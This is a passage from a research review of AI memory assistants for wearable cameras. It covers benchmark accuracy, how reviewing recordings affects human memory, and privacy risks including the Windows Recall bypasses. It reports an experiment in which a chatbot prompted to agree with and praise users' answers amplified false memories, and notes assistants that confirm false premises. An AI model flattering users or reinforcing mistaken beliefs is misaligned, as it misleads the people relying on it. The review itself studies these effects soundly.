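| Long-context agent | GPT-5.4 | 54.9% |
| WorldMM | GPT-5.4 | 49.6% |
| VideoRAG | GPT-5.4 | 46.5% |

EgoCITE led the two agents by 3.6 and 8.9 points, at a small fraction of the GPT-5.4 agent's cost. The agents beat every memory system except EgoCITE, so a poor search can reduce accuracy more than an overlong input does. EgoCITE's average lead was smaller on EgoMem, where it scored 79.2% with GPT-5.4 and 79.9% with Qwen, compared with 75.1% and 78.3% for the agents. The GPT-5.4 agent did better than EgoCITE on EgoMem questions that involve several events.

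EgoMem is easier partly because the right moment is easier to find. EgoCITE with GPT-5.4 found it for 89.6% of EgoMem questions and 49.6% of EgoLifeQA questions. A language model generated much of the material behind EgoMem, so its answers may also be easy to record in text.

VideoRAG (a different system from Video-RAG) answered 46.5% of EgoLifeQA questions correctly, but it retrieved the moment marked as containing the answer for only 2.0% of them. Counting retrievals within five minutes of that moment raises the rate to 6.2%. Guessing accounts for 25 points of its accuracy. The rest must come from unmarked moments that also contain the answer, or from options that a model can rule out by knowing roughly how the household lives. A correct answer on this test is therefore weak evidence that the system found the event.

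### Why the two papers don't share a ranking

EgoCITE scored 63.8% and MemLife 52.8%, but the scores aren't directly comparable because the questions, memories and models differed. Zhang and colleagues tested EgoCITE on 2,905 questions about several housemates, using captions written by people and GPT-5.4 to answer. Xiong and colleagues tested MemLife on 500 questions about one person, using a 9-billion-parameter model both to write memories from the video and to answer questions from them.

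WorldMM shows how much such choices matter, because three groups have run it on EgoLifeQA.

| Who ran WorldMM | Questions | Main model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues, its developers | 500 | GPT-5 | 65.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,905 | GPT-5.4 | 49.6% |
| Xiong and colleagues | 500 | Qwen3.5-9B | 42.2% |

The scores for one design span 23 points, twice the gap between EgoCITE and MemLife. The first two runs both used human captions and large GPT models, so the difference between their scores probably comes from the questions or details of the setup. Search scores also vary, with EgoRAG's hit rate at 4.3% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 29.6% in Xiong and colleagues'. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable, although researchers had more reason to tune their own system than its rivals.

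### When the reader gets the right evidence

Qwen3.5-9B answered 66.2% of the 500 EgoLifeQA questions correctly in the oracle test, which supplies the marked video directly, and 52.8% when it searched MemLife's text. If the marked evidence is complete, better search and better memories together could raise this model's accuracy by about 13 points. It would still miss about 34% of the questions, for reasons that include misread details in the video, mistakes in reasoning, and faulty marked evidence or official answers.

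Guessing makes even 66.2% look better than it is. If a reader knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest, then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

An accuracy of 66.2% corresponds to k = 55%, and EgoCITE's 63.8% corresponds to k = 52%. Real readers can often rule out an option or two, so the share of questions they answer without guessing may be even lower.

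The oracle score is an upper limit only for the reader model used to measure it. Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored higher while doing their own searching in MemLife. The marked evidence can also be too narrow, because the annotators usually marked one moment, while a question about a habit may need evidence from several days.

On SuperMemory-VQA, Xiong and colleagues also gave the reader MemLife's written entries for the marked moments.

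| Question type | After a normal search | With the entries for the marked moments |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 63.4% | 74.0% |
| Intentions | 77.4% | 89.2% |
| Order of events | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| Object locations | 52.3% | 47.7% |
| In-context retrieval | 43.2% | 38.6% |
| Visual details | 44.1% | 38.2% |

For questions about conversations and intentions, the answer was often in the memory, but the search missed it or buried it among other entries. Giving the model the right entries didn't help with object locations and visual details. It answered five or six fewer questions correctly, perhaps because a normal search also returns nearby entries with useful context.

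### Order, counting and habits

EgoMemReason has the most detailed results for questions that combine several moments. Wang and colleagues tested 17 systems, and the best overall, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 39.6%. The table shows the highest score any system reached on each task. No single system achieved all of these scores, so together they slightly overstate how well any one system performs.

| Task | Questions | Guessing | Best score | Best model |
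|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking an object's changes | 100 | 19.6% | 46% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Counting distinct objects | 100 | 16.7% | 50% | Molmo2-8B |
| Putting events in order | 100 | 11.1% | 44% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Finding an event from several clues | 100 | 17.3% | 44% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Where the wearer usually does something | 50 | 19.3% | 50% | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| What the wearer usually does next | 50 | 19.2% | 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

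The oddest result was in counting, where Molmo2-8B, a small open model, scored 50%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 28% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 26%. Wang and colleagues credit Molmo2's training in pointing at objects and tracking them. To count mugs over a week, a system has to recognize that Tuesday's blue mug is the same one as Monday's, and general language skill doesn't help much with that. Alam and colleagues found related failures in SuperMemory-VQA, where summaries reduce a series of near-identical actions to phrases such as "some items".

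Questions about order get harder as the evidence is spread over more video. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-8B, grouping questions by how much video someone would have to search to find all the evidence. Accuracy on the two event tasks was 31.1% for 8 to 16 hours, 23.0% for 16 to 32 hours, and 13.5% for more than 32 hours, which is about the accuracy expected from guessing. Accuracy on the two object tasks stayed near 30% throughout.

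In these tests, the general-purpose models received at most 1,024 frames, spread evenly from the start of the recording to the moment of the question. Over a 44-hour week, that is one frame every two and a half minutes, so most brief actions never appeared. Wang and colleagues found that adding frames did not consistently improve accuracy, but even their largest number of frames left these gaps. The four systems that search the record did no better. WorldMM scored 30.6%, and the best of the four scored 34.0%.

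Wang and colleagues also inspected Gemini 3 Flash's failures in a random sample of 100 questions. The model missed important visual information in 32% of the failures and misread details in 28%. In another 32% it identified the right details but reasoned badly, and in 8% it reasoned correctly but then gave the wrong answer.

Xiong and colleagues wrote a smaller test of recurring events, with 100 questions such as which days of the week included grocery shopping. Two annotators checked each piece of evidence against the video. Some questions have several correct options, and the reader has to select exactly the right set, which makes lucky guesses rarer. MemLife with the 9B reader scored 52%, and the same reader scored 61% when given all the evidence.

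### From the first day to the seventh

Zhang and colleagues found that EgoCITE's running average accuracy on EgoLifeQA fell from 68.6% on first-day questions to 63.8% over the whole week, while the GPT-5.4 agent's fell from 66.8% to 54.9%. EgoCITE had the highest accuracy of all the systems from the third day onward. With one day of history, a model that receives all the text can do nearly as well as one that runs an elaborate search, but searching helps more as the record grows.

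SuperMemory-VQA provides little evidence here because most of its questions concern something that happened one or two hours earlier, though some reach back more than a week.

### How close the tests are to real use

All the systems in these comparisons had a list of possible answers, which a real wearer would not supply, so accuracy on open questions would probably be lower.

The scripted sessions in SuperMemory-VQA also differ from ordinary life. Participants first explored the house and noted where objects were, and they knew while wearing the glasses that the study was about memory. Eight of them later reviewed 18 questions from their own recordings. They agreed in 86% of responses that the questions captured real lapses of memory, and in 82% that the answers would be useful. This supports the choice of topics, but the survey did not measure whether participants had forgotten the answers.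 Alam and colleagues report no human score, so the 61.0% score can't be compared with what a wearer would remember unaided.

Human review only partly removes the bias in machine-written questions. The drafting model works from captions, so it is unlikely to ask about anything the captions omit. Wearers can ask about anything they recorded, so the scores may be too high for small objects that nobody was paying attention to. EgoMemReason's filter has the opposite effect, lowering some models' scores. Wang and colleagues discarded questions that at least two of a panel of three models could answer without video, and then tested models from that panel. This removed some of those models' lucky guesses but not Gemini 3 Flash's, since it wasn't on the panel, so its narrow lead is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

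The tests also cover few people. In SuperMemory-VQA, the best system averaged 62.1% per person, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points across the ten people. EgoLifeQA, EgoMem, EgoMemReason and Xiong and colleagues' test of recurring events all use data from the same six housemates in the same week, so a system that suits that household will score well on all four. Alam and colleagues published their answers to let others reproduce their results, so future models may be trained on those answers.

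None of these tests includes years of real video. LifeMem, the second half of LifeDialBench, covers a year, but its events and conversations are simulated.

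## What relying on the record does to a person's own memory

When a memory assistant answers a question about an event the user experienced, the answer may bring the event back to mind, or it may displace something the user remembered correctly. Most research on these effects used cameras, chatbots or edited pictures rather than assistants that answer questions about the wearer's own day.

### Picture review for people with memory impairment

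The evidence that reviewing a record helps memory comes mainly from studies of SenseCam, Microsoft's early wearable camera. Woodberry (2018) reports a test with six Alzheimer's patients and 40 events. Over two weeks, the patients reviewed SenseCam pictures of some events and a written diary of others. Five of the six recalled significantly more details with the pictures. Three months after the events, four of the five remaining patients still did, and the fifth showed no clear difference. In *SenseCam improves memory for recent events and quality of life*, Browne, Berry and colleagues followed a similar procedure with one patient. After six months, the patient recalled twice as many details with pictures as with a diary.

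In *The Cognitive Effects of Wearable Cameras in Mild Alzheimer Disease*, Silva, Pinho and colleagues compared SenseCam with a diary and with Memo+, a memory training program, in a trial of 51 patients in three groups. The SenseCam group had better autobiographical memory than either of the other groups, both after treatment and at follow-up. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with a diary alone, because the Memo+ patients also received training meant to help them.

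These studies are small, and the choice of comparison matters. Unlike a camera, a diary can record only what the patient remembers, and rehearsing a mistaken entry can reinforce a false memory, as *Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* points out.

The patients also went through their pictures repeatedly, so they were rehearsing the events. A wearer who asks where their passport is and hears "in the desk drawer" has rehearsed very little. SenseCam's results therefore support using a lifelog for guided review more than for looking things up.

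### Healthy users

Recent work with healthy people is less encouraging. In *Pixel Memories* (Elagroudy, Rzayev and colleagues, 2025), 11 young adults wore a camera for a month. On some days they watched a time-lapse of the previous day that lasted less than a minute. Each week they recalled as many events as they could, said when each one happened, and picked a photo of it so that software could check their answers.

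The summaries brought no measurable improvement in how many events people recalled or how accurately they dated them. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = P(data | summaries have an effect) / P(data | summaries have no effect)

The Bayes factor for the number of events was 0.398, so the data were about 2.5 times as likely if the summaries had no effect as if they had one. For accuracy it was 0.577, or about 1.7 times as likely. Both are weak evidence, and a study of 11 people could easily have missed a modest benefit.

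Participants overrated the accuracy of their recalled times in 75% of cases, but the scoring was strict. Someone who placed an event on the right day but at the wrong hour counted as overrating their memory if they believed the times were right.

Reviewing some moments may also weaken memory of others. Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018), in *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, took people on a campus tour of objects in different places, then showed them photos of half the objects from half the places and had them practice recalling the details. People later remembered more of the practiced objects. But they remembered fewer of the unpracticed objects from those same places than of objects from places they hadn't reviewed. Elagroudy and colleagues looked for a similar effect from their summaries and did not find one, though their participants only watched pictures, without practicing recall.

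In *Developing a Protocol Using Wearable Cameras for Memory Training With Older Adults*, Felinto, Worth and colleagues (2025) gave cameras and laptops to 15 healthy people aged 64 to 80 and asked them to judge which of two events from their own lives was more recent. The paper shows that the procedure is workable at home, but leaves the memory results for a later publication.

### Memoro: help during a conversation

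*Memoro* (Zulfikar, 2024) tested a system closer to a present-day assistant. The system stores transcribed speech and answers through a bone-conduction headset. The user can ask a question aloud, or press a button and let a language model infer from the conversation what they are trying to remember. If someone says "He likes Catan, Pandemic and..." and presses the button, Memoro should supply the third game.

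Twenty people aged 18 to 32 heard two-minute introductions to four fictional people, containing more details than anyone could easily remember. After a math task, they discussed each person with a researcher. Every participant tried four conditions: no assistant, an ordinary language model with full-length answers, and Memoro's two modes.

| Condition | Confidence in recall (out of 100) | Naturalness of conversation (out of 7) | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
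|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 43.1 | 5.75 | – | – |
| Plain language model | 75.4 | 4.30 | 80.3% | 2.9% |
| Memoro, spoken question | 80.0 | 4.25 | 84.0% | 6.7% |
| Memoro, inferred question | 77.1 | 4.55 | 70.7% | 23.5% |

(The remaining answers were mostly speech-recognition errors or correct statements that the information was missing.)

Confidence rose by more than 30 points, but participants were rating how well they felt they could recall things *with* the device, and the study did not test them later without it. Participants also felt they acted less naturally when using any of the assistants, although ratings of attention, eye contact and relaxation did not change significantly.

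Participants were almost as confident when nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong as when 7% were. This may be because, as Zulfikar reports, they could spot inaccurate answers and ask again. But they had heard the details minutes earlier, so someone asking about last month would find mistakes harder to catch.

*REMORA* (2026), which presents a newer voice-based assistant, notes that evaluations of Memoro and similar wearables have focused on what the assistant tells people and when. The effect of months of use on unaided memory therefore remains largely unexamined.

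### Planting false memories

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group took a memory test right after the video. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, in a written survey or from one of two chatbots. One misleading question mentioned the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

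The scripted chatbot only asked the questions. The generative one also responded to the answers, and the researchers had prompted it to agree with them and reinforce them. When a participant accepted the detail about the car, the chatbot confirmed it, elaborated on it and praised the participant's attention. The table shows the average number of the five false details that people later reported as memories.

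| Group | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions alone caused many of the false memories. The generative chatbot's agreement and praise raised the rate about ten points above the scripted chatbot's. After a week, the gap between the generative chatbot group and the group without questions had shrunk from 25.6 points to 16.4, because the group without questions had made more mistakes. People were about twice as confident in their false memories after the generative chatbot as without questioning, but still less than half as confident as they were in their true memories.

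In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images, gave them an unrelated task and then showed them a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same images, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos made from the originals, or AI-generated videos made from the edited versions. The last group reported 2.05 times as many false memories as the group that saw the originals again, and was 1.19 times as confident in them. The researchers supplied the pictures, so the experiment does not show how easily people would accept a changed picture of their own kitchen.

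Neither experiment tested a memory assistant, so applying the results to one is an inference. Suppose the wearer put their passport in a suitcase but asks, "Which drawer did I put my passport in?" An assistant that answers "The top one, just after your phone call" has accepted a false premise and added a detail, much as Chan and colleagues' chatbot did. Gemini 3 Flash made errors like this on SuperMemory-VQA.

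The effect could be stronger than in the experiments, because the wearer has forgotten the event and believes the answer comes from a recording. It could also be weaker, since the wearer can check the answer by opening the drawer. A wrong answer about what Maya promised last month is more dangerous because the wearer may have no way to check it.

Alam and colleagues' survey gives some idea of how often such errors might matter. Participants rated questions drafted from their own recordings, rather than listing questions they would want to ask. In 78% of responses, they agreed that the knowledge behind these questions would also help answer future ones, so a mistake in that knowledge could affect more than one answer.

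### Trusting the camera over one's own eyes

The closest test of people consulting their own recordings comes from research on police cameras. In *Law and (rec)order*, Adams, Paterson and colleagues (2020) had 97 students watch a staged theft in virtual reality while a simulated chest camera recorded it. A week later, half watched their footage and half watched a nature documentary, and everyone gave a final statement. Some had already written a first version and could now change it.

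People who watched the footage reported 42 to 47 correct details on average, compared with 29 for those who did not, and about one wrong detail instead of three. Those revising an earlier statement added more than ten correct details.

In a study described by the University of Sydney (2020), participants who watched footage from their chest-mounted cameras deleted an average of 2.3 correct details from their accounts, while those who watched a documentary instead deleted almost none. The deleted details were mainly things the camera had not recorded. Participants' heads pointed 38 degrees away from their chests on average, so they often saw things outside the camera's view. One participant had watched a drug deal with their head turned to the side, and removed every mention of it after seeing the footage.

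Adams and colleagues call this camera conformity. The participants were playing police officers and may have left out details they couldn't back up, rather than forgotten them. Results also varied widely around the average, and a few people probably made most of the deletions.

In the keys example, the equivalent is a gap in the recording at 8:40, when the wearer put the fruit bowl on top of the fridge. The wearer may dimly remember doing this, but the assistant reports that the keys are in a bowl on the counter and shows footage of them landing there. If the wearer reacts as Adams and colleagues' participants did, they will discard their correct memory.

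### Remembering less because there is a record

People may also try less hard to remember something they expect to look up later, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. In *Google Effects on Memory*, Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) had people type trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled more of them than those who expected it to save them.

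The evidence since then is mixed. Camerer and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate another experiment from the same paper, on whether hard questions make people think of computers. This casts doubt on the paper but doesn't directly refute its result about saving. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well only if they thought the saving was reliable. If so, people might offload little memory to today's error-prone assistants and more to reliable ones.

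Wearing a camera also differs from saving a file, because the wearer doesn't choose each thing to store. The camera studies here can't settle whether wearing one changes what people remember, because Elagroudy and colleagues' participants wore the camera on days with and without summaries, and all of Adams and colleagues' participants had one. Wearing a camera might instead help memory. Adams and colleagues note a suggestion from earlier SenseCam research that it makes a day more distinctive and so easier to remember.

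Some forgetting may be worth accepting if it frees attention for something else. Storm and Stone (2015) found that people who saved one file before studying a second remembered the second one better. A wearer who doesn't have to memorize a shopping list might likewise follow a conversation more closely. However, Memoro's lower ratings for naturalness suggest that using an assistant takes up some of that attention. Wearers also still have to remember anything they will need while the glasses are charging.

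### Showing the source, admitting doubt and declining

An assistant could show the clip behind each answer. *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Words* reports a study of 20 people using an augmented-reality memory aid. Pictures with text improved recall, made memories more vivid, and were the combination participants found most helpful. The reported measures don't show whether pictures helped anyone catch a wrong answer.

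Showing the wearer a clip would expose some errors, such as a caption that confuses a passport with a notebook, but not an outdated answer. If the keys were moved after 8:12, the clip from that time would still show them in the bowl on the counter, and seeing it could make the wearer surer of the wrong place. The assistant should therefore show the clip's time and whether the recording continues after it. A system that keeps only text has no clip to show, and generating a picture from a caption would bring back the risk that Pataranutaporn and colleagues found.

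Asking wearers what they remember before showing them the record might also help. In Adams and colleagues' study, people who wrote a first statement still deleted true details later, but that statement preserved what they had originally remembered. Trying to recall first would also give wearers some of the practice they miss when the system simply gives them the answer.

None of these experiments tested whether telling people that an answer is uncertain protects their memory. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that dropping the praise and confirmation would help, though their scripted chatbot, which gave neither, still misled people. Uncertainty is also hard to fit into a short answer. Memoro's spoken replies averaged 17 to 21 characters, which is enough to say "desk drawer" but leaves no room to explain where the answer came from.

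Declining to answer avoids planting a false detail, but an assistant that declines too often is of little use, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on SuperMemory-VQA showed. Memoro had the opposite problem. When it inferred the question, it correctly reported that it had no answer in only 0.7% of cases. For the keys, a partial answer would be better than either: "You put them in the fruit bowl at 8:12, and I have no recording of the kitchen after that." SuperMemory-VQA has no separate answer option for a reply that gives the last known location with a warning that it may be out of date.

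## What the record reveals about the wearer

Suppose the wearer takes a blood pressure tablet at 8:20, opens a letter from a clinic and tells Maya that money is tight. An assistant that records all this can later answer "Have I taken my tablet?" The same record could interest an insurer, an employer or an abusive partner. Several companies may also handle it before the wearer hears an answer.

### Where the data goes

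Encode-Store-Retrieve, the system from Shen and colleagues, sent its entire text record to OpenAI to make embeddings, although GPT-4 received only the text retrieved for each question. A system can avoid sending out the whole record by running its own embedding model, which takes far less computing power than running a large language model.

Most commercial glasses also rely on outside computers. Of the 12 products that Yuan and colleagues compare, 11 list a cloud AI service. The table shows how data moves through a typical design, in which a phone connects the glasses to the cloud.

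| Stage | What it holds | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Video and sound awaiting transfer | Someone who gets into a lost or stolen pair |
| Phone | Recordings awaiting upload, questions and answers | Anyone who can unlock it, or malicious software on it |
| Writer in the cloud | Frames and speech | The company that runs the model |
| Embedding service | The text of every entry | The company that runs the service |
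| Memory store | Entries, embeddings, summaries and perhaps video | Whoever holds the keys, or someone who breaks in |
| Reader in the cloud | The question and the retrieved entries | The company that runs the model |
| Answer | A short reply | People close enough to hear or see it |

Encryption can protect the data between these stages, but a cloud model ordinarily needs it in readable form. The company may promise not to keep or inspect the data, but the wearer has to trust that promise because no technical barrier enforces it. The wearer's questions can also reveal private information. "Where did I put the pregnancy test?" suggests a possible pregnancy, even if the stored record never leaves the phone.

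### What the video shows without the wearer's face

*EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much video from a head-mounted camera reveals about the wearer, even though the camera rarely films their face. It divides the wearer's privacy into three kinds and tests them with seven tasks. Demographic privacy covers gender, race and age group. Individual privacy covers identity, which the paper tests by having a model find the same wearer in other first-person videos or in videos filmed by someone else. Situational privacy covers the place and the exact moment of recording.

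The data came from two existing collections with matching first-person and third-person video. Ego-Exo4D supplied 5,625 clips of skilled activities in 131 places, and Charades-Ego supplied 4,000 clips that 112 people filmed in their homes. Where participants had not reported their own gender, race or age, five crowd workers judged them from third-person video. Some of the answers counted as correct are therefore the workers' perceptions, and the only categories are two genders, three racial groups and three age groups.

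The table shows the best results on Ego-Exo4D. The first results column covers general models used without further training, and the second covers models the researchers trained on labeled examples. For the first three tasks, the baseline appears to be the score from always choosing the most common group. For the others, it is random choice.

| What the model had to find | Without training | With training | Baseline |
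|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73.2% | 71.8% | 60.7% |
| Race | 65.4% | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Age group | 79.6% | 80.7% | 79.5% |
| Same wearer, first-person video | 4.9% | 81.3% | 0.6% |
| Same wearer, third-person video | 7.3% | 50.3% | 0.6% |
| Same place | 28.6% | 89.2% | not reported |
| Same moment | 2.0% | 15.4% | 0.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the accuracy of untrained models as 70 to 80% for identity, scene, gender and race. In the detailed results, only gender reaches that range without training. Race is slightly below it, and identity and scene reach it only with training.

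The age result is weaker than it looks, because always guessing the most common group would score almost the same. On the home videos, which had a different mix of ages, the model that had scored 79.6% fell to 32.9%, about the same as random guessing. Four trained models each scored exactly 29.7% there, which suggests they put nearly everyone in the same age group.

The identity result is more worrying for a lifelog. None of the people in the test videos appeared in the training videos, so the model had learned a general way of matching wearers. It still worked on the home videos, where the top result was the right person 72.5% of the time. Some matches may have come from recognizing a room, but that would be just as useful to someone trying to link an anonymous clip to one posted under the wearer's name.

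Li and colleagues found that one model focused most on the wearer's hands. A separate classifier using hands alone scored only 45.3% on gender, worse than a coin toss, so the models may also have relied on clothing or surroundings. Adding third-person footage from an outside collection raised the best untrained score on gender to 79.5%. Combining several clips of the same wearer instead, which is closer to what a lifelog contains, raised that score to 77.0% but slightly lowered the best score on race.

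These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. Real lifelogs also contain much clearer evidence about the wearer than short clips of activities do. An intruder with a whole day of video would seldom need to infer the wearer's gender from their hands, because the wearer passes mirrors, opens addressed envelopes and answers when someone calls their name.

### Whether text protects the wearer

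Shen and colleagues conclude that converting video into text can effectively safeguard privacy if the process is carefully managed. Seven of their 12 participants became less worried once they understood how the system encoded what it saw, though one of the seven was also among the four who remained uneasy. The explanation reassured people, but the researchers report no measurement of what an outsider could learn from the text, so the study doesn't show that the text is safe.

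A text caption omits some of what a recording reveals. It contains no face to match against other pictures and no recording of a voice. It leaves out most of the background, such as a prescription label that nobody was looking at. It also omits the hand shapes and movements that may have helped the models in EgoPrivacy.

But the writer exists to keep what matters to the wearer, and that is often private:

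| Detail | What text removes | What text can keep |
|---|---|---|
| People | Faces | Names, clothing and relationships |
| Conversations | The sound of voices | Who said what, and when |
| Health | The look of a tablet or a rash | "I take my blood pressure tablet" |
| Home | Most of the background | Rooms, possessions and where the keys are |
| Routines | The footage of each day | "I leave for work at nine" |

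One participant in Shen and colleagues' study could ask the system "do you think I eat healthily", a question it can answer only if the text records their meals. The paper's question templates include one about whom the wearer talked to in a given place. Li and colleagues list text descriptions among the methods that others have proposed for protecting privacy in first-person video, citing a system that captions pictures to monitor what people eat. That system may protect the other people at the table, but it has to keep a record of what the wearer eats. Li and colleagues also note that most work on privacy in such video has focused on the people in front of the camera.

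Text is also easier to misuse in bulk. Someone who steals a year of video has to process it to find the medical appointments, but someone who steals a year of captions can search for "clinic". The smallest captions described earlier come to about 1.25 gigabytes a year, so a thief could copy them quickly. To improve accuracy, memory systems replace "a woman" with "Maya", spell out what "it" refers to and turn repeated events into statements about habits. These changes help an intruder as much as the wearer.

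Neither paper measures how much private information captions or their embeddings reveal. EgoPrivacy's attacks use video, so its percentages don't apply to a text store. A fair test would give one group of investigators the video and another the captions, then compare how many facts about the wearer's health, contacts and routines each group recovered. Until then, the best assumption is that text removes biometric detail but the remaining information could still harm the wearer.

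### Recall, a visual memory for the PC

Microsoft's Recall, a product of this type available on some Windows 11 computers, takes a screenshot every few seconds, recognizes the text and lets the user search the results. It records a screen rather than a room, but like wearable systems, it collects data automatically and stores embeddings. Outside researchers have tested its defenses.

In 2024, the researcher Alexander Hagenah showed that attackers could extract Windows Recall's screenshots from an unencrypted database. Microsoft put Recall on hold that June, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign. Recall now stays off unless the user turns it on, and it keeps its data on the computer. It encrypts the screenshots, and also the embeddings because they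 "may reference private information extracted from snapshots". It ties the encryption keys to a security chip and the user's sign-in, and runs searches in an isolated part of the computer's memory.

Recall returned in April 2025, and in 2026 Hagenah published a way around the new defenses. He considers the encryption sound, but Recall has to decrypt a screenshot to display it. Once the user has signed in, another program running under the same account can take the decrypted content. Microsoft reviewed the report for a month and closed the case, saying the behavior was within Recall's documented design. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with the company, because the protection works as described until the user signs in.

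That defense has some merit, since malicious software running as the user can usually read their documents anyway. But Microsoft had also said the design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with a sign-in. An archive also increases the potential harm, because the software could take a record of past activity that includes things the user never chose to save. iTnews further reports that screenshots and some metadata could be extracted without the Windows Hello sign-in, which is harder to reconcile with the design.

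Recall's reach remains limited. According to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026), under 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it in April. A year earlier, the University of Pennsylvania had urged its administrators to disable it.

By October 2026 Microsoft was testing another approach, an app called Context Vault, also known as Project Pantheon. *Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes it as a searchable store for pages, files and recordings that the user deliberately saves. Microsoft has not confirmed a release, and there is no evidence that the app will replace Recall. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* describes the first reactions as still rather negative.

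Saving by hand keeps most private moments out of the store, but it also makes the store much less useful as an episodic memory, because people wouldn't think to save events like moving a fruit bowl. The test version can use cloud models and could let outside AI tools read the saved items, so it may share data more widely than Recall, even though it collects less.

### Processing at home and encrypting the store

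If the models run on the wearer's own equipment, the recordings don't have to go to cloud companies. The loss in accuracy depends on how large a model that equipment can run. In MemLife, the larger open model came within two points of Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the smaller one trailed it by 12 to 16. Glasses can't run either open model, so they would have to send the recordings to a computer at home. Recall's history shows that keeping the data local doesn't protect it from other software on the same machine.

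Encryption should not lower accuracy, because the system decrypts the same entries before it uses them. It protects the record on a lost device or in a stolen copy of the database, unless the thief also gets the keys. It gives little protection against someone who can get the assistant to answer questions. Recall requires a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and its authorization expires after a while. On glasses, frequent checks would be tiresome, but a long-lasting authorization would let anyone who picked them up ask about the wearer's day.

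### Leaving things out and keeping them briefly

A system can remove sensitive details before storing anything. Recall has a filter, on by default, that looks for passwords, national ID numbers and card numbers. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025) describes a test by The Register, a technology news site, in which the filter failed "in many cases". The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that in the same test the filter left out bank account numbers but saved screens showing the balance and deposits.

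A filter can detect a number in a known format relatively easily, but it would have to interpret the conversation to detect a remark that money is tight. Wearers may also need the details that a filter removes. If the system deletes every mention of medication, it can't tell them whether they have taken their tablet.

Two experiments described earlier give a rough idea of how much accuracy might be lost by protecting privacy. Names added at most about three points to MemLife's accuracy, so removing them might make little difference, but M3-Agent lost 11 points without its links between faces and voices. Neither experiment was designed to measure privacy protection, and MemLife's transcripts still contained spoken names.

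Retention limits reduce how much one break-in can expose. Microsoft lets users set how long Recall keeps its content and how much disk space it may use. For a wearable memory, deleting the video soon after captioning it is the limit that sacrifices the least performance. In MemLife's repeated runs, doing without the video lowered scores by 2.3 to 3.5 points on average.

Deleting the captions as well does more harm, because it makes every question about an older event unanswerable. A one-day limit would hardly affect most SuperMemory-VQA questions, which concern the previous hour or two, but the system could not help find a passport put away three weeks earlier. The limit also has to cover derived facts, or "I take blood pressure tablets" could stay in the store for years after the captions it came from were deleted.

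### Deleting a memory and everything made from it

If the wearer deletes the clip of the tablet at 8:20, the summaries, graphs and embeddings made from it may still contain the information. Microsoft lets users delete screenshots by time range, app or website, or search result, but the published design doesn't cover what happens to a deleted screenshot's embedding.

To delete reliably, a system has to keep track of where each item came from. Let S(m) be the set of recorded segments behind a memory item m. For a caption of segment c, S(m) is just {c}. For an item made from others,

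S(m) = S(m₁) ∪ S(m₂) ∪ … ∪ S(mₖ)

When the wearer deletes c, the system erases every item m for which S(m) = {c}. It must rebuild any other item whose set contains c, along with that item's embedding, from the remaining segments. The system must rebuild the daily summary from the surviving captions, because editing the old summary could leave traces of the tablet.

WorldMM can lose the record of a fact's sources when it merges facts, while the graph in *Remembering Through Change* keeps it. Tracing sources should not reduce accuracy on the memories that remain, but it takes some storage, and each deletion requires new calls to a language model. A system that has discarded the original captions can't rebuild its summaries and would have to delete them whole.

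Even perfect tracing may not do what the wearer wants. If they take a tablet every morning, deleting Tuesday's clip leaves the clips from other mornings, and the system would correctly infer from them again that the wearer takes blood pressure tablets. To remove the subject entirely, the wearer would have to find every entry about it, including "I swallow a pill from the white box". Search is unreliable for this, and the Lifelog Search Challenge team that never found all 12 flights would have left some behind if it had been deleting them.

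Training a model on personal data creates another copy of that data. EgoGPT learned the housemates' names through training, so erasing captions would not remove the names from the model. The surest remedy is to retrain an earlier version of the model without the deleted material. Removal is easier with TaskMem because the system could discard the few parameters it adds for each user. The wearer cannot directly delete copies that a cloud provider or an outside tool has already taken.

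Deletion can also make the remaining record misleading. If the wearer erases the clip from 8:40 because of something Maya said, the assistant will again answer that the keys are on the counter. The system could keep an empty marker for the missing half-minute and warn that the record is incomplete, but then anyone who gained access to the stored data would know that the wearer had removed something at 8:40.

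## People recorded without having chosen it

Suppose a woman named Priya tells the wearer at a party that her hospital is hiring and offers to recommend the wearer. A week later the wearer asks, "Who was the woman who could help me get a job?" A memory system can answer only if it kept Priya's name, face or words, and she never agreed to that. To get better at telling wearers whom they met, the system has to store more about people like her.

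A bystander is anyone the device records other than the wearer, including a friend who talks to the wearer all evening. Bystanders usually can't search the record, correct it or find out what it contains.

### What wearers and bystanders expect

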